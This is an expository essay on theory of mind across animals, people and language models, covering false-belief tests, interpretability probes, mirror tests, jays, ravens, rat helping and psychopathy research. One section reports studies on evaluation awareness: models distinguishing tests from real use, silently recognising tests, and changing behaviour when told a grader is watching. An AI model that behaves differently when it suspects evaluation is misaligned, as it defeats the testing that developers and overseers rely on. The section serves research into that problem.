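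Slater and colleagues also asked the models questions about stories in which someone had already achieved the same goals. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the odds of success on false-belief tasks were about eight times lower when it had to act than when it only had to answer questions. They found no clear difference for GPT-5. Part of the gap for the other models may come from planning, because a model that acts has to keep every goal satisfied at once, while one that answers questions can take them one at a time. GPT-5's results suggest that language models won't always have this gap.

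But the characters in these tasks don't do anything. They believe what they have observed, and the computer records it. A model can succeed by tracking who was in which room. That is part of mind-reading, but it leaves out everything a person might do unexpectedly.

A test is harder when the opponent responds to the player. In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had language models and people play a game in which an employee decides whether to work or shirk while an employer decides whether to inspect. The participants played the employee for 150 rounds. The employer was an algorithm that estimated what the employee expected it to do and adapted accordingly, so players who settled into a pattern did badly.

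GPT-5 averaged 26.6 points per round, not significantly different from the 67 people. GPT-4.1 averaged 18.5, but 27.8 when the prompt told it to predict the employer's choice before making its own. With the same prompt, DeepSeek's model rose from 18.0 to 25.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash from 14.2 to 22.4. These three models seem to have been able to predict the employer's choice already, but did not use that ability until the prompt told them to.

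Only GPT-4.1's predictions support this, since it predicted the employer's choice better than chance. DeepSeek's model did no better than chance, and Gemini did significantly worse, yet both earned far more than before. Sohail and colleagues found that groups that changed their choices more often also tended to earn more, so the prompt may have helped partly by making the models less repetitive. If a model scores better after being told to think about its opponent, that is therefore only weak evidence that it understands the opponent better.

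Conversely, a model can give the right answer but track the beliefs behind it badly. In *OmniToM*, Bawatneh, Sapkota and colleagues (2026) give the example of Alice moving a ball from a box to a basket while Bob is away. A model may say correctly that Bob will look in the box, but wrongly that Bob thinks Alice believes the ball is in the basket. They asked models to list the relevant beliefs of every character in 895 stories. The best score was 61.63%, on a measure that penalises both missing and superfluous beliefs. When the models only had to label beliefs from a list, for instance as true or false, the best accuracy was 85.95%.

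The lower figure is hard to interpret. Another language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, wrote the reference lists. The researchers chose it by comparing models with human annotations of 21 stories. Which beliefs are "relevant" to a story is also partly a matter of judgement, as Apperly and colleagues would expect. Still, Bawatneh and colleagues found that the models had particular trouble with who has access to which information, which matters most for false beliefs.

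### Matching answers or matching computations

Hu and colleagues think much of the dispute about language models comes from two ideas of what it means to have a theory of mind. Under the first, a model has a theory of mind if its answers match people's. Under the second, it must also reach those answers by the kind of computation people use. Kosinski's results are evidence of theory of mind in the first sense, and Ullman changed the stories to try to test for it in the second.

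A company can update a model on the very questions it failed, which Hu and colleagues call "training away". They compare this to a program that multiplies by looking up each product in a table. Whenever it got one wrong, its programmers could add the correct answer, and it would make fewer and fewer mistakes without ever learning to multiply. Outsiders can't rule out training away for models such as GPT-4, so Hu and colleagues recommend testing models that anyone can download and that don't change.

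Hu and colleagues favour testing whether a model computes as people do. I think they are right that correct answers alone will never settle the matter, but such a test requires knowing how people do it.

Psychologists still disagree about how people infer mental states. People may use inverse planning or simulation, and they may infer some mental states directly from visible cues, as in the motion rule. Requiring a model to use the same method as people may also be too strict. If an octopus or a visitor from another planet accurately predicted our behaviour in many kinds of new situations by its own method, we would hardly say that it had no understanding of our beliefs. It is more useful to ask whether a model has internal states that function as beliefs about beliefs, whatever method people use.

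### Reading and changing a model's internal states

Researchers can look for such states directly in a downloadable model. A language model represents each word, or piece of a word, as a long list of numbers, which it updates in a series of layers. Components called attention heads copy information from earlier words to later ones. A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict some fact from these numbers, like the classifiers that detected threats inside Maia-2.

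Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, used probes to look for two perspectives on a story, that of the reader, who knows the chocolate has moved, and that of the character, who doesn't. According to Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, simple probes could read off each agent's beliefs, and changing the internal representations substantially changed the model's performance on theory-of-mind tasks.

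*From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* (2025) describes how such a change works in a model that also handles video. The researchers train a separate probe on every attention head and pick the heads where the probes are most accurate. Each probe draws a boundary between two kinds of activity, such as those that go with true and false beliefs. The boundary gives a direction for pushing the head's activity, a technique called steering.

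Steering is better evidence than a probe alone. A probe could detect in the simulated chimpanzee's network whether the dominant saw the food, though the network didn't need any concept of seeing. If shifting the model's activity in a given direction changes its answers, the model is at least using some information that lies in that direction. But that information might only be a record that the character was out of the room. To tell the difference, we need to know how the model gets from the story to the answer.

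### How a model looks up a belief

Prakash and colleagues worked this out in some detail for very simple stories. Suppose Bob fills a bottle with beer, and then Carla fills a cup with coffee. Neither can see what the other does, and the containers are opaque. The researchers ask what Carla believes the cup contains. The right answer is "coffee", but it would be "unknown" if they asked what Bob believes the cup contains.

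Llama-3-70B, the model they studied most closely, first labels the characters, containers and drinks by order, marking Bob as the first character and Carla as the second. It then gathers the labels at the word for each drink, so that "coffee" carries the information that it goes with the second character and the second container.

When given the question, the model copies the labels for Carla and the cup to the last position in the text, where it produces the answer. Attention then looks back for a drink with matching labels, but retrieves only the drink's own label, "second drink". Some layers later, another lookback uses that label to find the word "coffee".

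Prakash and colleagues tested this account by transplanting activity into the model's run on the original story from its run on another. In the other story, Carla comes first and fills the cup with tea. When they transplanted the activity at the last position after layer 56, the answer changed from "coffee" to "tea", as expected if the activity already encoded the word itself. But the same transplant between layers 34 and 52 produced "beer", which is wrong in both stories. This makes sense only if the transplanted activity stood for "first drink", which the model then looked up in the original story.

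A sentence such as "Bob can observe Carla's actions" triggers another lookback. The model creates a label for the sentence and, when it processes the question, uses that label to retrieve information about Carla, apparently her order label. It then treats Bob as knowing about the coffee. When the researchers transplanted a label from a story where Bob could see Carla, the model's answer changed from "unknown" to the drink he would have seen.

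The researchers found similar results in two other models and with another set of stories, but the evidence is narrow. They analysed 80 examples at a time, all of which the model had answered correctly. In the main stories each container is filled only once, so a character can be ignorant of its contents but doesn't have a belief that has become false. The text also states outright who can see whom, much as the programmers told the simulated chimpanzee which way its rival was facing.

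The lookback mechanism also works in only one direction, forwards from what someone has seen to what they believe. Baker and colleagues note that an observer can reason this way or backwards, from what someone does to what they believe. A model would need something else to conclude from Sally opening a cupboard that she probably thinks the chocolate is inside, and these experiments don't show what that is.

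### What would change a sceptic's mind

A sceptic can accept all of this and still say that the model has no concept of belief. Looking up which drink goes with Carla and the cup is a general way of keeping track of things, and earlier research had found similar labels in tasks unrelated to minds. On this view, the model stores "Carla believes the cup contains coffee" in the same way as "the red box contains a key".

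The visibility lookback is some evidence against this, because it changes what the model attributes to Bob depending on what he can see. But the sceptic can reply that the model would treat a sentence such as "Bob's list includes everything on Carla's list" the same way.

A photograph of the open drawer, taken before Sally's chocolate moves, will go on showing the chocolate there, just as Sally will go on thinking it's there. A system that only keeps outdated records could handle both. But Sally's belief, like the guard's belief about the torch, differs from a photograph because it also affects what she does, what she tells others and what surprises her.

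Researchers could find the internal state that seems to represent Sally's belief in an ordinary false-belief story, and change it. The sceptic would struggle to explain the result if the model's answers about Sally then changed together, so that she now went to the cupboard, sent her brother there and was surprised to find it empty, while its answers about the photograph and the real chocolate stayed the same. The evidence against the sceptic would be stronger if the same state appeared when the model had to infer the belief from what Sally did, in a kind of story the researchers hadn't used to find it. If each answer depended on a different state, or the answers about the photograph changed too, the sceptic's explanation would be more plausible.

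Such a result would not answer the objection that the model feels nothing. Prakash and colleagues warn against treating their findings as evidence of sentience. The Bayesian account has no step that requires the observer to feel anything, although the people whose judgements it predicts were all conscious when they made them.

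## Working out how others see oneself

A thief can work out whether a guard can see him with the same geometry he would use for a torch on a crate. But while the guard mostly learns where the torch is, he forms an opinion of the thief, and what he does next depends on that opinion. The thief's estimate of that opinion is called meta-perception.

To use meta-perception, the thief has to work out whether the guard can see him, what the guard takes him for and what the guard will do about it. He can go wrong at each point. He may crouch behind a crate and forget that the lamp behind him throws his shadow across the floor. He may be sure he looks like a burglar when the guard has taken him for a new night-shift worker. Or he may be right that the guard has recognised a burglar, but run because he doesn't realise the guard is too frightened to chase him.

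Meta-perception is hard to demonstrate in an animal because the thief could make the same prediction just by reading behaviour. The M* chess algorithm contains an explicit model of how the opponent sees the program, but only because its designers included it.

The thief must also represent himself as one of the things the guard can see, a man in a dark jacket near the door. People don't usually think of themselves like this while they are busy. Philosophers and psychologists disagree about whether this outside view of oneself builds on self-knowledge or comes before it.

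### The man at the keyhole

In *Being and Nothingness* (1943), Jean-Paul Sartre describes a jealous man looking through a keyhole. The man is absorbed in what is happening in the room and isn't thinking about himself. Then he hears footsteps in the corridor and feels ashamed. Another person can now see him and judge him as a man spying at a door. For Sartre, the shame is itself the man's recognition that he is what the other person sees, rather than a feeling that comes after he has worked this out. The man also can't fully know or control how that person sees him.

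Sartre allows that the footsteps may be a false alarm, and that the man may look up, find the corridor empty and still be too ashamed to go on. Sartre took this to show that we are always exposed to other people's view, whether or not anyone in particular is looking. A simpler explanation is that the man's shame follows from a false belief that someone saw him. People can also recognise that someone has caught them without feeling ashamed. A burglar may know exactly what the guard thinks of him and only be annoyed. Sartre is probably right about how it feels to discover one has been seen, at least for someone who cares what others think, but that doesn't establish that the discovery requires a feeling.

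The American philosopher George Herbert Mead described how people might come to see themselves from the outside. In lectures published in 1934 as *Mind, Self, and Society*, he pointed out that speakers hear their own words much as listeners do, so they can respond to themselves as others would. Children practise this in play, by acting as the shopkeeper and then the customer. A game such as baseball demands more, because a child on first base has to keep in mind what all the other players expect of the first baseman. Mead thought that a self consists of these organised attitudes of others, which he called the "me", together with the person's response to them, the "I". On this account, a child can't use an already finished self to understand other people.

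Dix (2017), in *I in an other's eye*, turned a similar idea into an evolutionary sequence. A bear that sees a hunter runs away or attacks. A hunter who can predict this does better, because he knows to move slowly or wait by the waterhole. He needs only some model of bears for this and doesn't have to imagine being one. Predicting another person is more complicated, because her state of mind includes a model of him. If she reaches for her axe when he walks up with a spear, and he can work out that she thinks he is aggressive, he can lower the spear and avoid a fight. He now has a model of his own intentions as part of his model of her. In the last step, he learns to use that model directly, without first working out what she thinks.

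Dix's main argument is that every step in this sequence would have been useful immediately, whereas it is hard to say what an animal would gain from knowing its own mind before it understood others' minds. He accepts that nobody can prove such an account, since thoughts leave no fossils. He also limits it to explicit knowledge of one's own thoughts and goals. He doesn't claim to explain felt experience that involves no thought about oneself, such as that of a person gazing at clouds.

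One difficulty is that the man with the spear has to notice that the woman is *wrong* about him, which seems to require that he already knows he means no harm. Dix could answer that the man only needs a peaceful intention, which can guide his hand even if he couldn't describe it. That may explain why he lowers the spear, but it is less clear that it explains how he could think she is mistaken.

### Gallup's mirror

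The psychologist Gordon Gallup proposed the opposite order, in which self-awareness comes first. He argued that an animal that can become the object of its own attention can use its own experience to work out what others are experiencing. On his account, animals that lack self-awareness shouldn't be able to do this.

In *Knowing you, knowing me*, a lecture at Gresham College in London, Kendrick describes the mirror test for self-awareness that Gallup published in 1970. Gallup gave chimpanzees a mirror for ten days. At first they treated the reflection as another chimpanzee, but later they made faces at it and used it to inspect parts of their bodies that they couldn't normally see. He then anaesthetised them and put dye over one eye and on the tip of the opposite ear. When they woke up and saw the mirror, they touched the marks.

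In Kendrick's totals, now old, 73 of 163 chimpanzees, 5 of 6 orang-utans and 6 of 23 gorillas passed the mirror test. Children usually pass at 18 to 24 months. A failure is hard to interpret because the animal may not care about the mark. A gorilla or other ape rewarded for touching a spot of laser light could use the mirror to find spots under its chin but not on its forehead. Monkeys with years of mirror experience still failed the test, although they learned to use a mirror to see someone approaching from behind.

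Passing the mirror test shows that an animal connects the image with its own body. It could learn this by noticing that the image moves exactly when it does, without thinking about its own mind. The cleaner wrasse, a small reef fish that eats parasites off other fish, illustrates this problem. In 2019 Masanori Kohda and colleagues reported that three of four marked wrasse scraped their throats on the bottom of the tank after seeing the mark in a mirror. In a 2022 follow-up, all 14 new fish did this when the mark was brown, like a parasite, but only when there was a mirror. Blue and green marks didn't have this effect.

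Gallup has disputed that wrasse recognise themselves. If they do pass his test, either they are self-aware in the sense he thought necessary for mind-reading, or the test measures something narrower. The second seems more likely, and if so, a chimpanzee's pass is also weaker evidence of self-awareness than Gallup supposed.

The chimpanzees that begged from a person with a bucket over her head are also a problem for Gallup's theory. Kendrick reports that they played with buckets on their own heads and lifted them when they bumped into things. They evidently knew that a bucket blocked their own view, yet they didn't apply this to the person. The later competitions over fruit suggest that begging tests underestimate chimpanzees, so this result isn't decisive. But it shows that an animal with the relevant experience may not always use it to understand someone else, even if its species passes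 the mirror test.

Evidence from children is mixed. They recognise themselves in a mirror long before they pass the standard false-belief tests, which fits Gallup's order. But Dix, drawing on work by Michael Tomasello, points out that infants follow other people's gaze from about nine months and begin to show signs of shyness around their first birthday, when they may be noticing that people sometimes look at them. He also cites evidence that children don't think or talk about their own mental states any earlier than about other people's. If the two abilities develop together, neither theory is right about which comes first.

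### Jays that have been thieves

Western scrub jays hide food and steal what other jays have hidden. In *Social cognition by food-caching corvids*, Clayton, Dally and Emery (2007) report that jays that have been thieves themselves take extra precautions when a potential thief has watched them hide food.

Emery and Clayton had tested this with 21 hand-raised jays. Each jay had 15 minutes to hide wax worms in a tray of sand, either in view of a jay in a nearby cage or with a towel blocking that bird's view. Three hours later, each jay got its tray back along with a new one, and could eat the worms or hide them again without the other jay seeing.

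In an earlier study, seven of the birds had watched other jays hide food and then stolen it, seven had stolen food without watching another jay hide it, and seven had only watched. The table gives the average share of recovered worms that the birds hid again. The birds that had both watched and stolen were tested twice, first in Davis, California, and then in Cambridge.

| Earlier experience | Hid food while watched | Hid food in private |
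|---|---|---|
| Watched and stole (Davis) | 44% | 6% |
| Watched and stole (Cambridge) | 28% | 8% |
| Only stole | 44% | 9% |
| Only watched | 10% | 6% |

The jays that had stolen mostly used new hiding places after another jay had watched them. The birds that had only watched showed a small difference that was not statistically significant.

In another test, the experienced thieves hid worms in one tray while another jay watched and in a second tray in private, one right after the other. When they got both trays back, they re-hid an average of 2.0 worms from the watched tray and 0.14 from the private one. Dally, Emery and Clayton (2006) found in *Food-Caching Western Scrub-Jays Keep Track of Who Was Watching When* that jays also remember which individual was watching. According to Science News' *Jay Watch*, when a jay returned and one of the original watchers was present, it mainly moved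 food from the tray that watcher had seen it use.

A jay that has stolen food may move its own because it knows what it would do if it saw where food was hidden, and expects other jays to do the same. A jay that responds only to others' behaviour could instead follow the simpler rule of moving any food it buried while another jay was nearby. Stealing might switch this rule on without giving the jay any idea of what the watcher knows.

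Van der Vaart, Verbrugge and Hemelrijk (2012), in *Corvid Re-Caching without 'Theory of Mind'*, offered another explanation. They programmed a "virtual bird" that hides more food when it is stressed. Its stress rises when another bird watches it, especially a dominant one, and when it finds that food is missing. University of Groningen's *Hiding behaviour of the scrub jay* reports that the virtual bird re-hid food as real jays do, without any insight into what other birds think. Thom and Clayton (2013), in *Re-caching by Western Scrub-Jays (Aphelocoma californica) Cannot Be Attributed to Stress*, then tested real birds and confirmed that jays preferred to move food that another bird had watched them hide, but found no evidence that stress made them hide more. This counts against the stress model but not against the simpler rule.

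### A raven and an empty room

The jays had seen the watcher while hiding food, so they could have been responding to the memory of a head turned towards them. In *Ravens attribute visual access to unseen competitors*, Bugnyar, Reber and Buckner (2016) tried to remove this cue as well.

The researchers used two rooms connected by windows with wooden covers, and drilled a small peephole in each cover. They first recorded how ravens hid food with the windows open, when other ravens could see them, and with the windows covered, when they could only hear the other ravens. Each raven then learned to look through a peephole and watch a person hide cheese in the next room. Afterwards, it had to find the cheese within 30 seconds, twice in a row on two consecutive days. One of the ten ravens was scared of the peepholes and dropped out.

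In the test, the windows were covered but one peephole was open. The next room held only a hidden loudspeaker that played recorded raven sounds. The nine ravens finished hiding their food faster than they had with the windows covered and the peepholes closed (p = 0.012), and they went back to improve their hiding places less often (p = 0.024). Neither measure differed significantly from when other ravens could see them, but a study of nine birds could easily have missed a difference.

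This is quite close to Sartre's false alarm, since the ravens acted as if someone might be watching even though the room was empty. Bugnyar and colleagues argue that the ravens generalised from their own experience of looking through the hole. The ravens still hid food and went back to look at it, so their behaviour doesn't look like a general reaction to strange sounds. It doesn't fit the stress model either, which predicts more hiding and more return visits.

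Some doubts remain, partly because two things changed at once between the conditions. The comparison condition had live ravens behind closed peepholes, while the test had a loudspeaker and an open peephole. During training, a person had also handled food on the other side of the open hole. The logical problem from the ape experiments applies here too, since a raven might represent only that a clear line runs through the hole to its food. The ravens also didn't reliably take account of what someone could see through the hole. They made an average of 2.78 caches out of view of the open peephole and 1.78 in view of it, but the difference was not significant.

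The jays seem to draw on their experience as thieves, and the ravens on their experience of looking through the hole. This supports Gallup's idea of projection from oneself to others. But neither scrub jays nor ravens have clearly passed the mirror test, so the projection apparently doesn't require whatever that test measures, which counts against another part of his theory.

The bird experiments give little support to Dix's theory either. A jay that moves its worms only needs to represent that a rival knows where they are, not what the rival thinks of the jay. None of these experiments tested whether jays represent what rivals think of them.

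### How well people know the impression they make

With people, researchers can compare someone's guess about another person's opinion of them with the opinion itself. In a typical study, members of a small group rate one another, for instance on how talkative they are, and guess how each of the others rated them. In 1993 David Kenny and Bella DePaulo reviewed eight studies that allowed this comparison.

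Kenny and DePaulo found that people have a fairly good idea of how others see them in general, but concluded that they have very little insight into how one person's view of them differs from another's. If a group finds Ann talkative, she usually knows it. But if Ben finds her more talkative than Carla does, Ann is unlikely to know it.

They also concluded that people mostly base these guesses on how they see themselves, and make little use of other people's reactions. Ann thinks that she is talkative and assumes that everyone has noticed. Such guesses are often right, because others have seen the same behaviour she has. The finding is closer to Gallup's order than to Mead's or Dix's, at least in adults, though it doesn't rule out that Ann first came to see herself as talkative because of what people told her as a child. Erika Carlson and colleagues later found that people do have some knowledge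 of how others' views of them differ from their own.

Some of the mistakes are systematic. Thomas Gilovich and colleagues asked students to put on a T-shirt with a picture of the singer Barry Manilow, which they found embarrassing, and walk into a room of other students. The wearers guessed that about half the others would notice who was on the shirt, but only about a quarter did. Erica Boothby and colleagues found that strangers who had talked to each other tended to underestimate how much the other person liked them.

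All these people were conscious, and many were probably self-conscious in the everyday sense. Evidently, neither is enough to make people accurate about how others see them. Embarrassment, which Sartre thought reveals how others see us, may even have made the students overestimate how many people were looking.

### Language models that recognise a test

Developers test language models before release, but the results may be misleading if a model behaves differently during a test. Researchers therefore measure whether models can tell tests from real use, an ability they call evaluation awareness. It sounds like meta-perception, since a model that recognises a test might be said to know that someone is watching and judging it.

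The usual method is to show a model the record of a conversation and ask whether it came from a test or from real use. Researchers report the result as AUROC, the probability that the model gives a higher "test" score to a randomly chosen test than to a randomly chosen real conversation, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 study by Needham and colleagues in which the best of nine models reached 0.83 on records from 61 sources, compared with a human baseline of 0.92.

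Li and colleagues tested 12 models, most of them newer, which scored between 0.76 and 0.89. The team used a different set of records and didn't test people on it, so it is unclear whether the best models have caught up with humans. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested 37 smaller models that anyone can download, using only chats from the 2025 study. The best scored 0.714, below the paper's stated human baseline of 0.819.

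A model could do well at detecting tests by recognising their usual format. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) separates the two abilities by rewriting real requests in the rigid format of a test and including conversational material used as a test. When Nayan and colleagues tried 32 models on this design, the best score was 0.622, and several models that had done well on the chats fell to about chance. These models classified nearly everything in test format as a test, including the real requests.

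Li and colleagues found another sign that models respond to style. Every model used as a judge tended to rate conversations written by Claude models as more like real use than those written by other models. Which model wrote the replies accounted for about 11% of the variation in scores for real conversations, though it should have made no difference. On average, models scored conversations from their own family nearly the same as those from other families. The judges seem to be classifying texts, which they can do without any view of themselves.

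A model may also recognise a test when asked but not mention it otherwise. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reports tests by the UK's AI Security Institute on two versions of Anthropic's Claude. When asked afterwards, the newer version identified 45.5% of tests, up from 12.5% for the older one, but it said without prompting that it was being tested in only 2.3% of cases, down from 11.0%. A model's silence is therefore poor evidence that it hasn't recognised a test. The rise in detection is hard to interpret without knowing how often each version mistakes real use for a test.

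Information about tests can affect what models do. Li and colleagues cite several experiments in which researchers changed internal activity associated with recognising a test, and the models' safety-related behaviour changed too. But this effect needn't involve the tester's opinion. Nayan and colleagues gave 35 models harmful requests, and on average the models complied with 18.0% of them. Compliance fell to 13.2% when the researchers told the models in the prompt that a grader would assess the answer, and to 12.2% when they told them that the situation was real. If the models had been responding specifically to a grader's judgement, the first statement should have had an effect that the second didn't. On average, both statements seem to have made the models more cautious.

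A better test of meta-perception would keep the conversation the same and change only what the evaluator can see. One evaluator might read only a model's final answer, while another also reads the steps that led to it. A model that can work out how it comes across should predict that a lucky guess will impress the first evaluator more than the second. It should also predict this when the prompt uses unfamiliar wording to describe what each evaluator reads, since it then can't rely on a phrase it has learned to associate with tests.

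That would show that the model can predict an opinion about *an* assistant, but it might do this equally well for an assistant in someone else's conversation. To show that the model connects the opinion with itself, researchers would have to check whether the prediction changes its next answer, much as seeing its reflection changes what the wrasse does with its own throat.

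## Sharing another's feelings and caring about them: rats, autism and psychopathy

Suppose the guard's hands are shaking, and the thief helps him by putting down his crowbar. The thief has probably noticed the shaking and taken it as a sign of distress, then suddenly felt uneasy himself, then realised that the fear is the guard's, and then wanted it to stop.

These steps can happen in a different order. The thief might work out that the guard must be frightened before he sees any sign of it, and feel uneasy only when he thinks about the guard's fear.

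Psychologists call it emotional contagion when someone catches another's feeling without attributing it to them. A baby who cries because the baby in the next cot is crying probably doesn't think about the other baby's sadness. Emotional contagion is a minimal kind of affective empathy. *Feeling, caring, knowing* (Jones, Happé and colleagues, 2010) uses "affective empathy" more narrowly, for people who resonate with another's feelings while understanding that these are distinct from their own.

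### Rats that open doors

There is good evidence of contagion in rodents. In 2006 Dale Langford and colleagues found that mice given injections that caused stomach pain writhed more when a cagemate beside them was also in pain. In 2019 Maria Carrillo and colleagues reported that some cells in a rat's anterior cingulate cortex, a region towards the front of the brain, respond both when the rat is in pain and when it watches another rat get a shock. When the researchers shut this region down, rats froze less when they saw another rat get a shock, but still froze at a sound they had learned to fear.

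Ben-Ami Bartal, Decety and Mason (2011), in *Empathy and Pro-Social Behavior in Rats*, tested whether rats also do something about another rat's distress. They put a rat in an arena with a cagemate locked in a narrow tube that only the free rat could open. After several sessions, the free rats opened the door quickly and apparently on purpose, but they didn't open tubes that were empty or held an object. According to Discover's *Empathic rats spring each other from jail*, all the females and three-quarters of the males opened the door. When a second tube held chocolate, the rats opened both tubes and typically shared the chocolate.

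A rat could do all this without any view about what its cagemate believes. It only has to be affected by the cagemate's distress and learn what makes the distress stop. But the rat may have wanted something else, such as company. Ben-Ami Bartal and colleagues had tried to rule this out with a version in which the door released the cagemate into a separate arena. The rats kept opening it. Alan Silberberg and colleagues objected in 2014 that the order of the tests mattered, because these rats had already learned to open the door when it brought them a companion. In their experiment, rats that began with the separate compartment didn't learn to open the door as readily.

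The dispute has continued. *The social life of Norway rats (Rattus norvegicus)*, a review, favors the empathy explanation. It cites a second experiment in which rats freed others without getting any contact, and another in which they freed only stressed partners. In *Female rats release a trapped cagemate following shaping of the door opening*, Blystad, Andersen and Johansen (2019) first trained all the rats to open the door. The rats then opened it sooner and more often for a cagemate than for an empty tube, but rats that wanted company would do the same.

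Critics have also questioned whether the rat in the tube is distressed. Nugroho, Kusrohmaniah and colleagues (2024), in *No evidence tube entrapment distresses rodents in typical empathy tests*, left an open tube in a hamster's enclosure and found that the hamster tended to stay near or inside it. They then locked the hamster in for fifteen minutes at a time, and it still went back in afterwards. Hamsters burrow and live alone, so this is weak evidence about rats. But the empathy explanation requires the tube to be unpleasant for the rat, and we can't assume it is just because a person would hate it.

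A drug experiment gives better evidence that the free rat's own feelings matter. Ben-Ami Bartal, Shan and colleagues (2016), in *Anxiolytic Treatment Impairs Helping Behavior in Rats*, gave free rats midazolam, which reduces anxiety. The treated rats freed their cagemates less often. They still opened a tube with chocolate in it, so the drug hadn't just made them too sleepy or clumsy to work the door. If a rat has to be upset in order to help, the second link in the chain contributes to helping. The company explanation could also account for the result if anxious rats want company more.

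Even if the rat acts because its cagemate's distress upsets it, it might only be trying to make itself feel better. *Why help others?* describes an experiment from the 1960s in which rats pressed a bar that relieved another rat hanging in a harness. Lavery and Foley soon replied that rats will also press a bar to turn off a burst of white noise, so the bar pressing alone doesn't show that the rats cared about the one in the harness.

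One way to test whether a rat helps out of concern or to relieve its own distress is to give it an easier way out. In 2019 Joana Carvalheiro and colleagues added to the arena a dark compartment where the free rat could get away from the tube and the bright light. All but one of the rats with this option still learned to open the door, though they took longer than rats that couldn't leave. So escaping the other's distress is probably not their only motive. The rats also did not open the door any faster when the trapped rat struggled more, which is evidence against the idea that distress drives the helping.

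The earlier candidate table lists rats as sharing others' feelings but not reading their minds. The evidence for contagion supports this, and the evidence for helping is at least consistent with it. Whether rats have concern in the strict sense, for the other's sake, is much less certain.

### What a psychopathy score measures

People with psychopathy seem to have the opposite profile. Clinicians describe them as charming, manipulative, callous and impulsive, with shallow emotions and little remorse. The standard diagnostic tool for adults is Robert Hare's Psychopathy Checklist-Revised, or PCL-R. An assessor interviews the person, reads their file and scores them 0, 1 or 2 on each of 20 items. In the United States, a score of 30 or more out of 40 counts as psychopathy. *Cognitive Empathy in Subtypes of Antisocial Individuals* (Chang, Tillem and colleagues, 2021) estimates that 15–25% of adult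 prisoners and about 1% of the general population meet the criterion.

Researchers often divide the items into two factors. Factor 1 covers how people feel and how they deal with others, including their charm and lack of remorse. Factor 2 covers an unstable and antisocial way of life.

Lack of empathy is an item on the checklist, so a study that finds less empathy in people with high scores is partly circular. But a person can reach the diagnostic cutoff of 30 without that item. Only four of the twenty items are about shallow or missing emotion, and someone who got no points for any of them could in principle still score 32 from the rest. Two people with the diagnosis may therefore differ in whether they lack empathy.

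Clinicians don't diagnose psychopathy in children. Researchers instead look for callous-unemotional traits, such as a lack of guilt, in children who also behave badly.

### Two groups of boys

Jones and colleagues compared 96 boys aged 9 to 16. Twenty-one had psychopathic tendencies, meaning serious conduct problems with callous-unemotional traits, and 21 were autistic. Another 23 had conduct problems without those traits, and 31 boys from ordinary schools formed a comparison group.

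The boys heard stories in which they hurt another boy, sometimes to get something they wanted, and rated how much they would care about the results. When they hurt him to get what they wanted, the boys with psychopathic tendencies cared less than the comparison boys about making him feel bad. The autistic boys didn't differ from the comparison boys. The experimenters also asked how strongly the boys would feel various emotions, such as guilt if they had made a quiet girl cry.

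The researchers tested mind-reading with a story about a boy and a girl who have some chocolate to share. The boy hides it in his bag when the girl is out of sight, but he doesn't know that she is watching him through the window. A child has to attribute a belief about a belief to say where the boy thinks the girl will look. In a second test, the boys in the study described short films of two triangles, a little like Heider and Simmel's, in which one triangle might be trying to trick the other. The table gives the average scores.

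| Group | Own fear (maximum 4) | Chocolate story (maximum 14) | Mental states in triangle films (maximum 20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychopathic tendencies | 2.28 | 14.00 | 12.26 |
| Autism | 3.09 | 13.20 | 11.19 |
| Conduct problems only | 2.54 | 13.65 | 13.16 |
| Comparison | 2.90 | 13.93 | 13.75 |

Every boy with psychopathic tendencies got full marks for the chocolate story. They evidently had no trouble understanding beliefs about beliefs, at least when asked directly. They also expected to feel less fear than the comparison boys did.

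The mind-reading evidence for this apparent double dissociation is weaker than it seems, although Jones and colleagues treat the results as one. The chocolate story was so easy that all four groups scored near the maximum. The triangle films were harder, and the boys with psychopathic tendencies scored between the autistic boys and the comparison boys, without differing significantly from either. With groups of about twenty, the study could easily have missed a modest weakness in mind-reading.

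The empathy measure is also limited mostly to concern, because the boys said how much they *would* care about a victim whose feelings the story had already described. A boy who said he wouldn't care might still share the victim's distress, or he might have given that answer because he enjoyed saying it to an adult.

*Dissecting empathy* (Lockwood, Bird and colleagues, 2013) came closer to measuring shared feeling. It asked 110 healthy adults to rate their own feelings as they looked at photographs of emotional faces, then to describe triangle films like those the boys saw. People with more psychopathic traits reported weaker feelings in response to the faces (a correlation of −0.26) but described the triangles about as well as others did (−0.05). People with more autistic traits did slightly worse with the triangles (−0.21), but their feelings in response to the faces were not significantly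 weaker (−0.10).

These correlations fit the pattern in the boys, but they are small. Psychopathic traits account for about 7% of the variation in how people responded to the faces. The two abilities correlated with each other at 0.40, more strongly than either did with any of the traits, so they are far from independent in ordinary people.

### Imagining a finger in a door

Jean Decety, one of the researchers in the original rat experiment, also studied prisoners. Decety, Chen and colleagues scanned the brains of 121 male prisoners while the men looked at photographs of hands and feet (*An fMRI study of affective perspective taking in individuals with psychopathy*, 2013). Some photographs showed a painful accident, such as a finger caught in a door, and others showed a similar scene without the accident. The men had to imagine the scene happening to themselves in some blocks and to someone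 else in others. Of the 121 men, 37 had PCL-R scores of at least 30 and 40 had scores of 20 or lower.

When the high scorers imagined their own pain, the brain regions that usually respond to pain were active, and the anterior insula, which tracks the state of the body, responded more strongly than in the low scorers. It responded less when the high scorers imagined someone else's pain. The amygdala's response to another's pain was also weaker in men with higher Factor 1 scores.

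This study is useful because it compares the two instructions. These men seem to react to the thought of a crushed finger if it is their own, whereas a general lack of reaction to unpleasant pictures would have shown up under both instructions.

This evidence is indirect, though, because, as Decety and colleagues point out, these regions respond to anything important or threatening, not just to pain. A weak response in the insula could mean that the men didn't share the other person's pain, or that they found the picture less worth attending to. The correlations with psychopathy scores were again around −0.26. The high scorers also showed more activity in the ventral striatum, a region involved in reward, and Decety and colleagues suggest that they might have enjoyed imagining another's pain. That is possible, but the ventral striatum is active in many situations, so its activity alone doesn't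 show that they enjoyed it.

Harma Meffert and colleagues, also in 2013, got a more hopeful result with a different instruction. They compared 18 offenders with psychopathy to 26 other people. Participants watched films of one hand touching another, for instance stroking or hurting it, and then had the same things done to their own hands in the scanner. When they simply watched, the brain regions that responded when their own hands were touched were less active in the offenders than in the others. When the experimenters then told everyone to try to feel with the people in the films, the difference between the groups became much smaller.

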